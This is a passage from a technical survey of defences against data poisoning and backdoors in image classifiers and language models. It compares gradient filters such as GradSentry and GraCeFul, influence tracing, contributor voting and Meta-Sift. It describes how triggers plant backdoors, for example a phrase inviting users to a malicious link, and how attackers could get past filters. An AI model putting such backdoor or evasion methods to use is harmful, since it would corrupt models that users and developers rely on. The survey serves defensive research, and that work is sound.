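| Dynamic (a different trigger in each picture) | 95.2% | 94.2% | 0.8% |
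| PCBA (correct labels) | 99.9% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Average of ten attacks | 94.5% | 28.2% | 0.4% |
| Average accuracy | 94.5% | 83.7% | 93.4% |

Li and colleagues had reduced the Dynamic attack's success rate to 18.5% on a smaller network, so their method may depend heavily on the network or the settings. The two groups also report different effects on clean training data, where the method still isolates 1% of the examples and trains the network to get them wrong. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%. Zhu and colleagues, using the same type of network, found a fall from 91.2% to 70.4%. Zhu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but a defender who doesn't know whether the data contains poison should take the larger fall seriously. With the decoy, accuracy on clean data was 90.4%, and training took about 27% longer than usual.

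Zhu and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to defeat the decoy, and none succeeded more than 2% of the time. The attackers had to design their triggers on their own network, and the triggers worked less well on a network that started from different random weights.

The size of the small branch may be a bigger problem. WaNet succeeded 1.3% of the time when the branch had two blocks, but more than 80% of the time when it had one or three. Zhu and colleagues have a rule for choosing the size from the main network's structure, and suggest adjusting it when new attacks appear. But without the trigger, a defender wouldn't know an adjustment was needed.

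### Who can obtain the losses

To use early losses for detection, the defender needs each example's loss from the first epochs. The trainer can record these with little storage, since 20 epochs of CIFAR-10 produce only a million numbers. But recording alone gives the weak results in the "ordinary training" column above. To widen the gap or add a decoy, the defender must be able to change the training process.

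Averaged loss curves, like those that fine-tuning services report, can't replace per-example losses, because a few poisoned examples barely change the average. Losses computed from the final checkpoint don't help either, because by the end of training both clean and poisoned examples have low losses.

A data curator can train a surrogate on the same data with the changed loss, then examine the isolated examples by hand. This could show that the data contains poison, but removing only those examples would leave most of the poison in the data. The decoy is less useful to a curator because it produces a clean model rather than a list of suspected examples.

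Someone who downloads a model can't use the detection step, but may be able to use the unlearning step. Li and colleagues started with four backdoored networks and 500 clean pictures. They used another method to reconstruct the triggers from the weights, then trained the networks to stop responding to those triggers, which reduced the attacks' success rates from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3%.

### When the model sees each document once

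All these methods for neural networks rely on repeated passes through the data. But in pretraining, a language model is typically trained on most documents about once. The trainer can record a document's loss when the model reaches it, but that single measurement is taken before the model has learned from the document, so it doesn't show how quickly the loss falls afterwards.

To get a loss curve for each document, the trainer has to save checkpoints and compute the document's loss at each one. Computing a loss takes roughly a third as much computation as training on the same text, so scoring a whole corpus at three checkpoints takes about as much as training the model again. Scoring a random 1% of the documents would take far less, but the sample would include only two or three of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents.

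Even a full set of loss curves might mislead a defender who looks for low losses. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens. A model can learn to produce random tokens after a trigger, but it can't predict which ones come next. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, their average loss can't fall below ln 50,000, or about 10.8, unless the model memorises the document. This poison would have an unusually high loss throughout training. The older filter might catch it, along with any clean text that is hard to predict, such as lists of passwords or serial numbers.

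Koh and colleagues tested the older loss filter, along with others, on a model that saw each example only once. Their attacks had assumed a fully trained model. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but most of the other filters did no better than before. This is mildly encouraging, although the model was a linear spam classifier and an attacker who expected a single pass over the data could plan for it.

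Fine-tuning is a more promising setting because the datasets are smaller and trainers often go through them several times. The model has also already learned its ordinary task, so the poison may be easier to separate. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an image model pretrained on clean data, the size of the decoy hardly mattered. Even a single-block decoy reduced the attack success rate from 97.3% to 2.7%.

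## Detection from gradients before fine-tuning a language model

A trainer has to start training on the suspect data to use early losses, but gradients can be useful before then. Anyone with a fine-tuning dataset and the weights of the model they plan to fine-tune can compute how each example would change those weights, without updating the model. Like the activation filters that run before training, gradient methods of this kind have to rely on what a poisoned example teaches, since the trigger doesn't stand out yet.

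### Scoring the spread of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example by how evenly its gradient is spread over different directions. They expect a clean example to push the weights mainly in a few directions that already matter to the model. A poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which they argue spreads its gradient more widely. Their method has five steps:

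1. Compute the example's gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the last activation into one logit for each token. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix has 32,000 rows (one per token) and 4,096 columns.
2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns, to save time.
3. Compute the 16 largest singular values of what remains. These measure the gradient's strength along its 16 main directions.
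4. Divide each singular value by their total, which gives 16 shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and compute the normalised entropy.
5. Discard every example whose entropy is above a threshold.

The normalised entropy is

−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ ln *p*₁₆) / ln 16

The normalized entropy of the singular values is 0 when the whole gradient lies along one direction and 1 when all 16 directions are equally strong. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1, with the rest zero, give 0.23. Eight equal values, with the rest zero, give 0.75.

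To choose the threshold, Zhao and colleagues draw a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and take the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, for instance because the data is clean, they use 0.7.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets: WebQA, FreebaseQA, CoQA and Natural Questions. They poisoned 10% of the examples in each dataset with one of four triggers: rare tokens such as "cf", a sentence about a 3D movie, two words in different parts of the prompt, or text rewritten in the style of the Bible. The poisoned answers all included the same phrase, an invitation to click on a malicious link.

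Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 49.8% to 99.5%. The filter found every poisoned example and reduced the rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so checking the 3,401 examples in WebQA took less than two minutes. It also found every poisoned example at each poison rate that Zhao and colleagues tried, from 1% to 90%.

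The four attacks used in these 16 tests present the filter with nearly the same task, because the original model has not learned any of the triggers and the phrase is always the same. On three of the datasets, changing the trigger moved the filter's F1 score (explained below) by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, which uses less computation by training only small added matrices. The detection scores were identical in all 16 cases, as expected, because the filter runs before either kind of training begins.

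### How many clean examples it discards

Recall is the share of the poison that a filter finds, and precision is the share of the discarded examples that really are poison. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71.5% on WebQA with BadNets, the rare-token attack. This implies a precision of 0.715 / (2 − 0.715), or about 56%. WebQA had 340 poisoned examples and 3,061 clean ones, so the filter discarded about 611 examples, including 271 clean ones (about 9% of the clean data).

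The table gives the same calculation for the other datasets, again with BadNets. The last column is for GraCeFul, an older filter that also uses gradients.

| Dataset | Poison found | F1 | Clean examples discarded | Poison found by GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 71.5% | 8.9% | 88.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8% | 0.04% | 100% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 97.6% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

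Zhao and colleagues also ran their filter on unpoisoned data. It discarded 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets, which is consistent with the figures above.

Losing 9% of a fine-tuning set is usually tolerable. The model's accuracy on WebQA was slightly higher than after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data for two of the triggers, and 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower for the other two. But the number of false alarms doesn't fall when less of the data is poisoned. If only 1% of WebQA were poisoned and the filter still discarded 9% of the clean examples, about nine in ten of the discarded examples would be clean. Inspecting the flagged examples by hand, or tracing who supplied them, would then take far more work, and at the scale of a web corpus the same error rate would be prohibitive.

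### Clustering the same gradients

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraCeFul, which starts from the same output-layer gradient but compares examples with each other. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each example's gradient, rewriting the grid of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slowest 1/64 of the waves, compresses them to 32 numbers per example, divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

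The wave transform is hard to interpret here. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, but rows of this gradient are neighbours only because their tokens have consecutive numbers in the vocabulary. The clusters may separate simply because every poisoned answer contains the same phrase, which gives the gradients of the poisoned examples a large part in common regardless of the transform. Testing poison with varied responses would help to settle this, but Wu and colleagues didn't do so.

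After fine-tuning on the filtered data, both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B had an attack success rate of 0% across the four datasets and three attacks. On CoQA, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. CUBE, a method that clusters activations, took 114 minutes because it first trains the model on the suspect data for one epoch. CUBE also removed the backdoors, but it discarded many more clean examples.

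In the WebQA test in the table, GraCeFul had a recall of 88.5% and an F1 of 93.9%, which implies a precision of about 100%. It discarded almost no clean examples but left 39 poisoned ones in the data. The attack still failed every time after fine-tuning, so a defender doesn't always have to find every poisoned example.

Like activation clustering, GraCeFul always returns two clusters, even when none of the data is poisoned. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on clean WebQA data, it discarded 48% of the examples. It also treats the smaller cluster as the poison, so it removes the wrong one if most of the data is poisoned. GradSentry scores each example separately and avoids both problems, although its threshold still depends on the other examples' scores.

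Both groups found that detection depends on which layer the gradients come from. When Wu and colleagues took gradients from the first attention layer instead, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99% of the time on FreebaseQA. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, several modules in the middle of the network gave an F1 of 18.2%, the same as discarding the whole dataset when 10% of it is poison. Some modules in the last layer worked nearly as well as the output layer, but others had an F1 below 30%.

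In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take gradients with respect to the activations rather than the weights. Their method relies on a model that has already learned the backdoor.

### One term for each token

In the earlier two-class example, the gradient for the last layer's weights was the gradient at the logits multiplied by the activation. A language model makes one prediction per token, so its output-layer gradient is a sum with one such product for each token that counts towards the loss. Zhao and colleagues give the formula in an appendix:

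gradient = Σ (predicted probabilities − correct token) × last activation

Here the correct token is written as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. If the loss averages over tokens instead of summing, every entry of the gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the normalised entropy stays the same.

The formula has two consequences that Zhao and colleagues don't mention. First, computing this gradient needs no backward pass through the network, because a forward pass produces the activations and probabilities, and multiplying them gives the gradient. Second, the filter can avoid building the large matrix, because the singular values of a gradient with five terms can be computed from two 5-by-5 tables of dot products. This could reduce the memory demands that Wu and colleagues list as a limitation of GraCeFul. The defender still needs the weights, or at least the last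 activations, which a fine-tuning service doesn't return.

The number of terms in the sum also limits the entropy. Each product has only one nonzero singular value, so a gradient with *T* terms has at most *T*. The entropy is highest when these are all equal, so its maximum is ln *T* / ln 16 for up to 16 tokens. Keeping only part of the matrix, as GradSentry does, can't raise this limit.

| Tokens that count towards the loss | Highest possible entropy |
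|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 16 or more | 1.00 |

The two-class example illustrates the first row. With either label, the gradient for A's weights is the negative of the gradient for B's, so there is only one direction and the entropy is 0. The false label made the gradient more than seven times as long, but the entropy does not depend on length.

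### Is the filter measuring answer length?

Whether this limit matters depends on which tokens count towards the loss. In fine-tuning, trainers often count only the response, not the prompt. If Zhao and colleagues did this, an answer of six tokens or fewer can never exceed their fallback threshold of 0.7, whatever its content.

Wu and colleagues report that the average answer in these four datasets is between 4.8 and 5.6 tokens long. An answer of five tokens can't score above 0.58. The phrase about the malicious link adds about a dozen tokens, so an average poisoned answer has about 17 and can score up to 1. The filter could therefore separate most of the poison from most of the clean data only because the poisoned answers are about three times as long.

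Zhao and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendices which tokens they count, and neither do Wu and colleagues. Some indirect evidence suggests that the prompts are left out. CoQA examples include a passage to read, so their inputs average 467 tokens, compared with 84 in FreebaseQA. If the prompts counted, the malicious phrase would add only about 3% to the tokens in a typical CoQA example and should be harder to detect there than in FreebaseQA. But the filter did equally well on both, and with full fine-tuning Zhao and colleagues report best thresholds of 0.756 to 0.759 for CoQA and 0.755 to 0.758 for FreebaseQA. An answer needs at least nine tokens to score that high. If the prompts counted, nearly every example would also have more than 16 tokens, so the limit would be irrelevant.

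Answer length might also explain the false alarms on WebQA. In training, Wu and colleagues prompt the model to list all relevant answers to each WebQA question. One of their example questions is which country borders Slovakia, and a full list of its five neighbours would run to about ten tokens. They use the same prompt for FreebaseQA, which had almost no false alarms, but its questions may have fewer answers each, and the average lengths don't show how many lists are long. If the filter does discard long lists, the accuracy test might miss the damage, because in testing they prompt for a single answer, generally within five words.

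Length may not be the whole explanation. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently add very little to the gradient, and similar activations share a direction, so a long answer can still have low entropy. Poisoned answers might score higher than clean answers of the same length. Testing this would require a control for length, such as clean answers of about 17 tokens or poisoned answers of about five, but Zhao and colleagues report neither.

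Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the filter works. This attacker added harmless sentences before the question and kept only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer, followed by the usual phrase. The filter still found all the poison. They conclude that the signal is intrinsic to backdoors, but the attacker never shortened the phrase, so even these answers had about a dozen tokens. They acknowledge that a stronger attacker could choose examples specifically to reduce the entropy, and leave this for future work.

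Without a length control, Zhao and colleagues' results show only that the filter detects a long, fixed phrase added to short answers, which is a narrower claim than the one they make. If only answers count towards the loss, the filter would miss an attack that changes "no" to "yes" or swaps one name for another, since all those answers would fall below the limit. In ordinary instruction data, it could flag clean responses, because many run to several sentences and could score as high as the poison. Zhao and colleagues found the same separation in six more models, but those tests don't rule out an effect of length because they used FreebaseQA and the same phrase.

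A defender can easily check for this by plotting each example's entropy against the number of tokens in its answer. If the flagged examples are just the long ones, the defender could have found them by counting tokens, without a model. The defender could also have found this particular poison by searching for repeated phrases, since 500 of the set's 5,000 answers contain the same words.

### Estimating influence from saved checkpoints

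The filters above check whether an example's gradient looks unusual. Influence estimates compare the gradients of two examples to work out how much training on one changed the model's loss on the other. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple version called TracIn.

A training step on example *z* moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, by an amount set by the learning rate *η*. If the step is small, the loss on another example *z*′ falls by about *η* times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. When the gradients point the same way, training on *z* helps with *z*′. When they point in opposite directions, it hurts. Adding this up over training gives the total influence of *z* on *z*′. Since nobody stores the weights at every step, TracIn uses saved checkpoints:

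influence of *z* on *z*′ = Σ *η* × (gradient for *z*) · (gradient for *z*′), summed over the checkpoints

A defender who hasn't seen an attack can still compute each example's influence on itself. For the false label in the two-class example, the gradient, written as one list, is (0.88, 1.76, −0.88, −1.76), and its dot product with itself is 7.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, TracIn predicts that one step will lower the loss by 0.77, and the actual fall was 0.73. For the correct label, the dot product is only 0.14, so a mislabelled example stands out at first. Once training has moved the logits to (0, 4), the false label's dot product is about 0.003. A defender therefore needs checkpoints from when the model was still learning the example.

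To test this, Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. They ranked the pictures by self-influence, using every 30th checkpoint of a 270-epoch run. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 50% for two older methods. On the MNIST digits, using checkpoints was only slightly less accurate than using every training step.

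Pruthi and colleagues looked for labelling errors without a trigger, which a network learns slowly, and their first checkpoint came after 30 epochs. In Li and colleagues' tests, the loss on most kinds of backdoor poison was almost zero after two epochs. A trainer who saves checkpoints to detect backdoors should therefore save several in the first few epochs.

The estimates have other weaknesses. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the theory behind TracIn assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which is unrealistic for modern models. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that a few unusual examples with very large gradients can appear more influential than they are.

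### Working back from an observed attack

Influence estimates are more useful once somebody has caught the model misbehaving. The defender can then take the input that set off the attack, together with the attacker's output, as *z*′ and look for the training examples that contributed most. The main obstacle for the other methods is that the defender doesn't know the trigger, but here the observed input contains it.

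*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this situation. The method needs the exact input, the wrong answer, the model, all its training data and the training pipeline. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then uses a fast form of unlearning to test whether each group caused the error. It discards the groups that did not and repeats the process on the rest until only the suspected poison remains.

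Shan and colleagues tested groups of examples because one poisoned example usually has little effect by itself. If 500 pictures contain the same trigger, a model trained without one of them can still learn the trigger from the other 499. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate the effect of removing a single example. When Shan and colleagues used them to trace a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, both precision and recall were below 69%. On a model trained on ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Pruthi and colleagues make a similar criticism of influence functions and argue that TracIn handles near-copies better because it credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

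Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, three with changed labels and three with correct labels. They emphasise precision because the aim is to identify who supplied the poison, and a false alarm could lead to a false accusation. They also adapted four existing defences, including spectral signatures, to the same task. Some worked on simple attacks, but all failed on stronger ones.

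Shan and colleagues' method may be less reliable on messier data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that it performs less well on ordinary, pooled training data when that data is unbalanced. They also extended the idea to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Their server stores the shared model and each participant's updates at selected rounds, then uses them to find the participants behind an attack.

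A company that trains its own models can meet all these requirements if it keeps its data and pipeline after deployment. Someone who downloads a model and catches it misbehaving usually has the attack input and the weights but not the training data, so they would have to take the evidence to whoever trained the model.

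## The data curator who does not train the model

A data curator can remove poison before it reaches any model, but usually doesn't see the finished model and may not know who will train on the data. The curator has the examples and may have records of who supplied them. A curator with enough computing power can also train a surrogate model.

### Reading the examples

The simplest check is to have people look at the data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works on 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 10% of its pictures poisoned by a different attack. The 48 experts hired for the test came from three data-labelling companies, and three of them checked each dataset.

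| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poison the experts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 92% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 89% |
| Picture only | 5 | Less than 14% |

The experts also flagged 9% of the clean pictures. Flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would catch about 10% of the poison, so the experts were barely better than chance when the labels were correct.

Simple statistics can find some of the poison that people miss. Zeng and colleagues also measured how far each picture was, pixel by pixel, from the average picture in its class. This took ten seconds and required no model. They kept the 1,000 pictures closest to their class averages. When the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole picture, this set contained 9% as much poison as a random selection would. When the trigger was a small BadNets patch, it contained slightly more than a random selection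 would. The faint pattern was easy to avoid on CIFAR-10 but not on larger ImageNet photographs, where clean pictures vary more.

For text, the equivalent checks look for repeated strings, near-duplicates and unusual mixtures of characters. All three could catch the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor, because each document opened with text copied from the Pile, a public text collection, and also contained the shared trigger and random tokens. But the same attacker could have used fluent text with a topic or style as the trigger, and these checks would have found little.

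A curator can also use a language model to screen examples for meaning. It would probably detect the fine-tuning poison used by Souly and colleagues, because those examples pair harmful requests with harmful answers. It is less reliable when the answers look harmless. In the DataShield experiments, the Dolly examples that Llama Guard ranked as safest did more damage than a random sample. Screening large datasets is also expensive. Xiao and Aranguri's language-model ranking cost about $500 for 378,341 examples, so a billion would cost about $1.3 million at the same rate.

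### Keeping the contributors' data separate

If several people supply the data, the curator can record who supplied what. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) uses these records to train a model that resists backdoors without identifying the poison or the attacker.

They train a separate model for each contributor. Each model learns from that contributor's labeled examples and from everyone else's examples with the labels removed. The models then vote on how to classify a new picture.

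Suppose one of five contributors adds a yellow square to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". That contributor's model learns to classify pictures with the square as deer. The other four models are trained on the same pictures without the false labels, so nothing in their training connects the square with deer. When the models classify a new picture of a truck with a yellow square, these four outvote the backdoored model four to one.

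Dawson and colleagues tested this with five contributors. One was an attacker who supplied 10% of the data, all of it poisoned. The table shows accuracy on test pictures that contain the trigger.

| Dataset | One model trained on merged data | One model per contributor, with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | 97.6% |

The defence also worked when three of the five contributors were attackers, with accuracy above 92% for every trigger. Each attacker used a different trigger and target class, so any one trigger affected only one of the five models. Three attackers who agreed on a trigger and a target class could win the vote, and so could one attacker with three accounts.

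Poison with correct labels might also get through. If an attacker puts the yellow square on pictures of deer, the other models may correctly guess that these unlabelled pictures show deer, and so learn to connect the square with deer. Dawson and colleagues tested only visible triggers with false labels.

Once the curator merges the contributions into one dataset, the link between examples and contributors is lost. A trainer who receives only the merged data can't use this defence, however much computing power they have. Dawson and colleagues point out that the curator can attach an anonymous tag to each example, which keeps the link without revealing who the contributors are.

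Contributor tags could also make a noisy filter more useful. Suppose a filter catches all poison but also flags 9% of clean examples. An honest contributor of 1,000 examples would have about 90 flagged, with a standard deviation of about 9. If 100 of another contributor's 1,000 examples are poisoned, the filter would flag about 181, made up of the 100 poisoned examples and about 81 clean ones. That is ten standard deviations above the honest contributor's total, even though nearly half of the flagged examples are clean. In practice, false alarms may cluster by contributor. For example, a filter that flags long answers would make anyone who writes them look suspicious. An attacker who spreads 250 documents over 250 websites would avoid this check.

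### Testing a surrogate with dropout

A curator without contributor records can train a surrogate model on the suspect data and check how the model behaves on each example. PSBD, by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Anti-Backdoor Learning), works this way.

The method uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's neurons. Trainers normally use dropout during training, but PSBD uses it afterwards:

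1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Record how much probability it gives its preferred class for each example.
3. Turn dropout on, run the example three more times, and average the probability for the same class.
4. Subtract this average from the original probability.
5. Flag the examples with the smallest differences.

For example, a network might give the correct label for a clean picture of a bird a probability of 0.98 without dropout, and 0.20, 0.05 and 0.11 in three runs with it. The average of the three is 0.12, so the difference is 0.86. For a poisoned picture, the probability might fall only from 0.99 to an average of 0.97, a difference of 0.02. Li and colleagues explain that dropout removes many of the details that identify a bird, while the link between the trigger and its label is strong enough to remain.

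On CIFAR-10, most of the clean pictures whose predicted class changed under dropout moved to the attacker's target class. A curator could use this to decide which class to inspect. On Tiny ImageNet, however, most moved to a different class.

PSBD needs extra clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, but the pictures don't need labels. The defender uses them to choose what share of neurons to switch off and to set the threshold so that a quarter of the clean pictures fall below it. PSBD would therefore probably flag a sizeable share of any dataset, even one without poison.

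Li and colleagues tested seven attacks, six of them at a 10% poison rate. Each cell in this table shows the share of poisoned data found, then the share of clean data flagged by mistake.

| Dataset | PSBD | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 43.9% / 45.6% | 92.3% / 40.6% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% / 19.2% | 45.1% / 48.6% | 55.6% / 48.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 46.6% / 50.2% | 53.6% / 49.7% |

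The poor results for spectral signatures may come partly from the high poison rate. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, as many as there are clean pictures in a class. If half of a class is poison, the class mean lies midway between the poisoned and clean pictures, so a score based on distance from the mean can't tell them apart. In the one CIFAR-10 test with 1% poison, spectral signatures did better, finding 60.8% of the poison and flagging 14.5% of the clean pictures.

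PSBD found 98.2% of the poison in that test, or 491 of 500 pictures, but it also flagged 18.4% of the clean ones, or about 9,100. Only about one in 20 flagged pictures was poisoned. A curator could discard all the flagged pictures and still have most of the dataset, but checking them by hand would take a long time. All of these tests used images, and Li and colleagues leave language for future work.

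### Sifting out a clean subset

Many defences need trusted clean data, and a curator who gets everything from strangers may not have any. Zeng and colleagues found that these defences are very sensitive to mistakes in that data. One detector caught 99.95% of BadNets poison when given 100 clean pictures, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. I-BAU, which removes backdoors from a finished model, reduced the attack success rate to 12.6% with 1,000 clean pictures, but the rate was 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

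Their solution, Meta-Sift, looks for a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean, instead of trying to find all the poison. A model trained only on clean data predicts poisoned examples badly, so the loss on a single held-out example is much higher when its label is false, as in the earlier two-class example. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the data that makes the held-out loss as high as possible.

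Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means "use for training" and 0 means "hold out":

1. Train a network on all the data for one epoch.
2. Go through the data once more. A second, very small network assigns each example a weight based on its loss. The main network learns mostly from examples with high weights, while the small network adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the rest.
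3. Repeat this several times with different random seeds.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur each picture at random, and average the weights that the trained networks give these altered copies.
5. Keep the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

The method needs labels and assumes that less than half the data is poisoned, but it doesn't need extra clean data. In tests of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, including three that didn't change the labels, it selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them. It took about 500 seconds, compared with 5,411 seconds to fully train an ordinary network.

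Zeng and colleagues also tried to choose clean examples with five existing methods, and each did worse than random selection against some attacks. One method treats examples with a high early loss as clean, because networks learn backdoors quickly. But randomly mislabelled examples also have a high early loss, so when the attacker assigned labels at random, the method chose 4.5 times as many bad examples as random selection would.

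Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as the subset it selects grows. On the traffic signs, it could choose about 4,000 clean examples when the attacker had only changed labels, but only about 2,000, or 5% of the dataset, against a correct-label attack. PSBD needs the same 5% share of clean data, so a curator could try using Meta-Sift to supply it, as long as they leave those examples out of the surrogate's training data. Neither group tested this combination.

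### An independent comparison

Abad and colleagues tested 15 published defences against five attacks on four types of network. The defences included Meta-Sift, spectral signatures and Anti-Backdoor Learning, but not PSBD. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows their averages on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is accuracy on ordinary pictures.

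| Poison rate | Meta-Sift | Spectral signatures | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 70.9% | – / 0.1% | – / 69.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% / 71.0% | 83.5% / 14.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% / 70.8% | 84.6% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% / 71.1% | 97.7% / 15.5% | 33.3% / 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.4% / 70.8% | No result | 100.0% / 0.1% |

Meta-Sift was the only defence that stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. With it, the model's accuracy was roughly 66% to 80%, depending on the network, which is close to the accuracy without a defence. Spectral signatures left the backdoors working and ruined accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced accuracy to about 0.1% whenever the data contained poison. With 1,000 classes, that is no better than guessing, so its low attack success rates don't show that it worked.

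The results on CIFAR-100 are very different. Meta-Sift's average accuracy was between 9% and 13% at every poison rate, including zero, so the attack can't be the main cause of the low accuracy. The attack success rate rose from 8.3% at 0.5% poison to 68.3% at 20%. Meta-Sift reduced the success rate of Narcissus, a correct-label attack, but only with accuracy in single digits.

The size of the clean subset may explain the low accuracy. A thousand pictures would be only ten for each class in CIFAR-100, far too few to train a network from scratch. A network already trained on clean photographs could stay accurate with much less data and would start without a backdoor. If the ImageNet tests started from such networks, that may explain much of Meta-Sift's success there. This is a guess, but a curator should check it before relying on the ImageNet results.

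Those results also cover only attacks that change the labels. Abad and colleagues tried Narcissus on ImageNet, but it succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence. A correct-label attack can poison at most one class, which is only about 0.1% of ImageNet.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A curator who has never seen the attack would have little basis for choosing better settings. Incompatibility Clustering, the only other defence in the comparison that works before training, also did badly. On CIFAR-100, BadNets still had a success rate of 93.8% after the defence was applied, and on ImageNet the defence did not finish within ten hours.

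### Finding 250 documents in a billion

These tests used poison rates of at least 0.5%, but a study by Souly and colleagues suggests that an attacker can succeed with far less. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In the study's largest dataset, of 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but they needed only 250.

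The researchers trained 72 models, including three copies of each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, at least four times their threshold for a working backdoor. It is still unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters.

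Suppose a curator has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches all 250 but also flags 9% of clean documents, as GradSentry did on WebQA. The filter would flag about 90 million clean documents, or 360,000 for each poisoned one. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in four million.

At GradSentry's speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, the filter would take 5,600 to 13,900 machine-hours. A hundred machines could finish in two to six days, though web documents would take more time because they are usually longer than WebQA's short questions and answers. Checking the flagged documents by hand would take much longer, about 250,000 person-hours at ten seconds each.

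The curator could instead discard all 90 million without reading them. Losing 9% of a web corpus might be acceptable, unless the filter mostly removed something valuable, such as text in rare languages. The filter also wouldn't need to catch every poisoned document. One hundred weren't enough in Souly and colleagues' tests, so removing 150 of the 250 might stop the attack. But an attacker who expected this could add more. To leave 250 in the data, the attacker would need 625 documents if the filter catches 60% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Filtering can therefore greatly increase the number of documents an attacker needs, even if some always get through. However, none of the filters described so far has been shown to catch a large share of the poison at this scale.

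Using a small surrogate saves less computation than it might seem to. Souly and colleagues backdoored their 600-million-parameter models with the same number of documents as their 13-billion-parameter ones, which suggests that a small surrogate can learn the same backdoor as a large model. But the standard amount of training text for the small model is 12 billion tokens, less than 5% of the large model's 260 billion, and a random sample of that size would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents. The surrogate would have to train on the whole corpus to learn the backdoor, which would take about a twentieth of the computation needed for the large model. The curator would then still need a way to find the backdoor in the surrogate.

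### When a surrogate can miss the problem

A surrogate is useful only if it reacts to the data the same way as the model that will train on it. This is likely when the poison links a visible trigger to a response, because any capable model can learn that link. It is less likely for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025.

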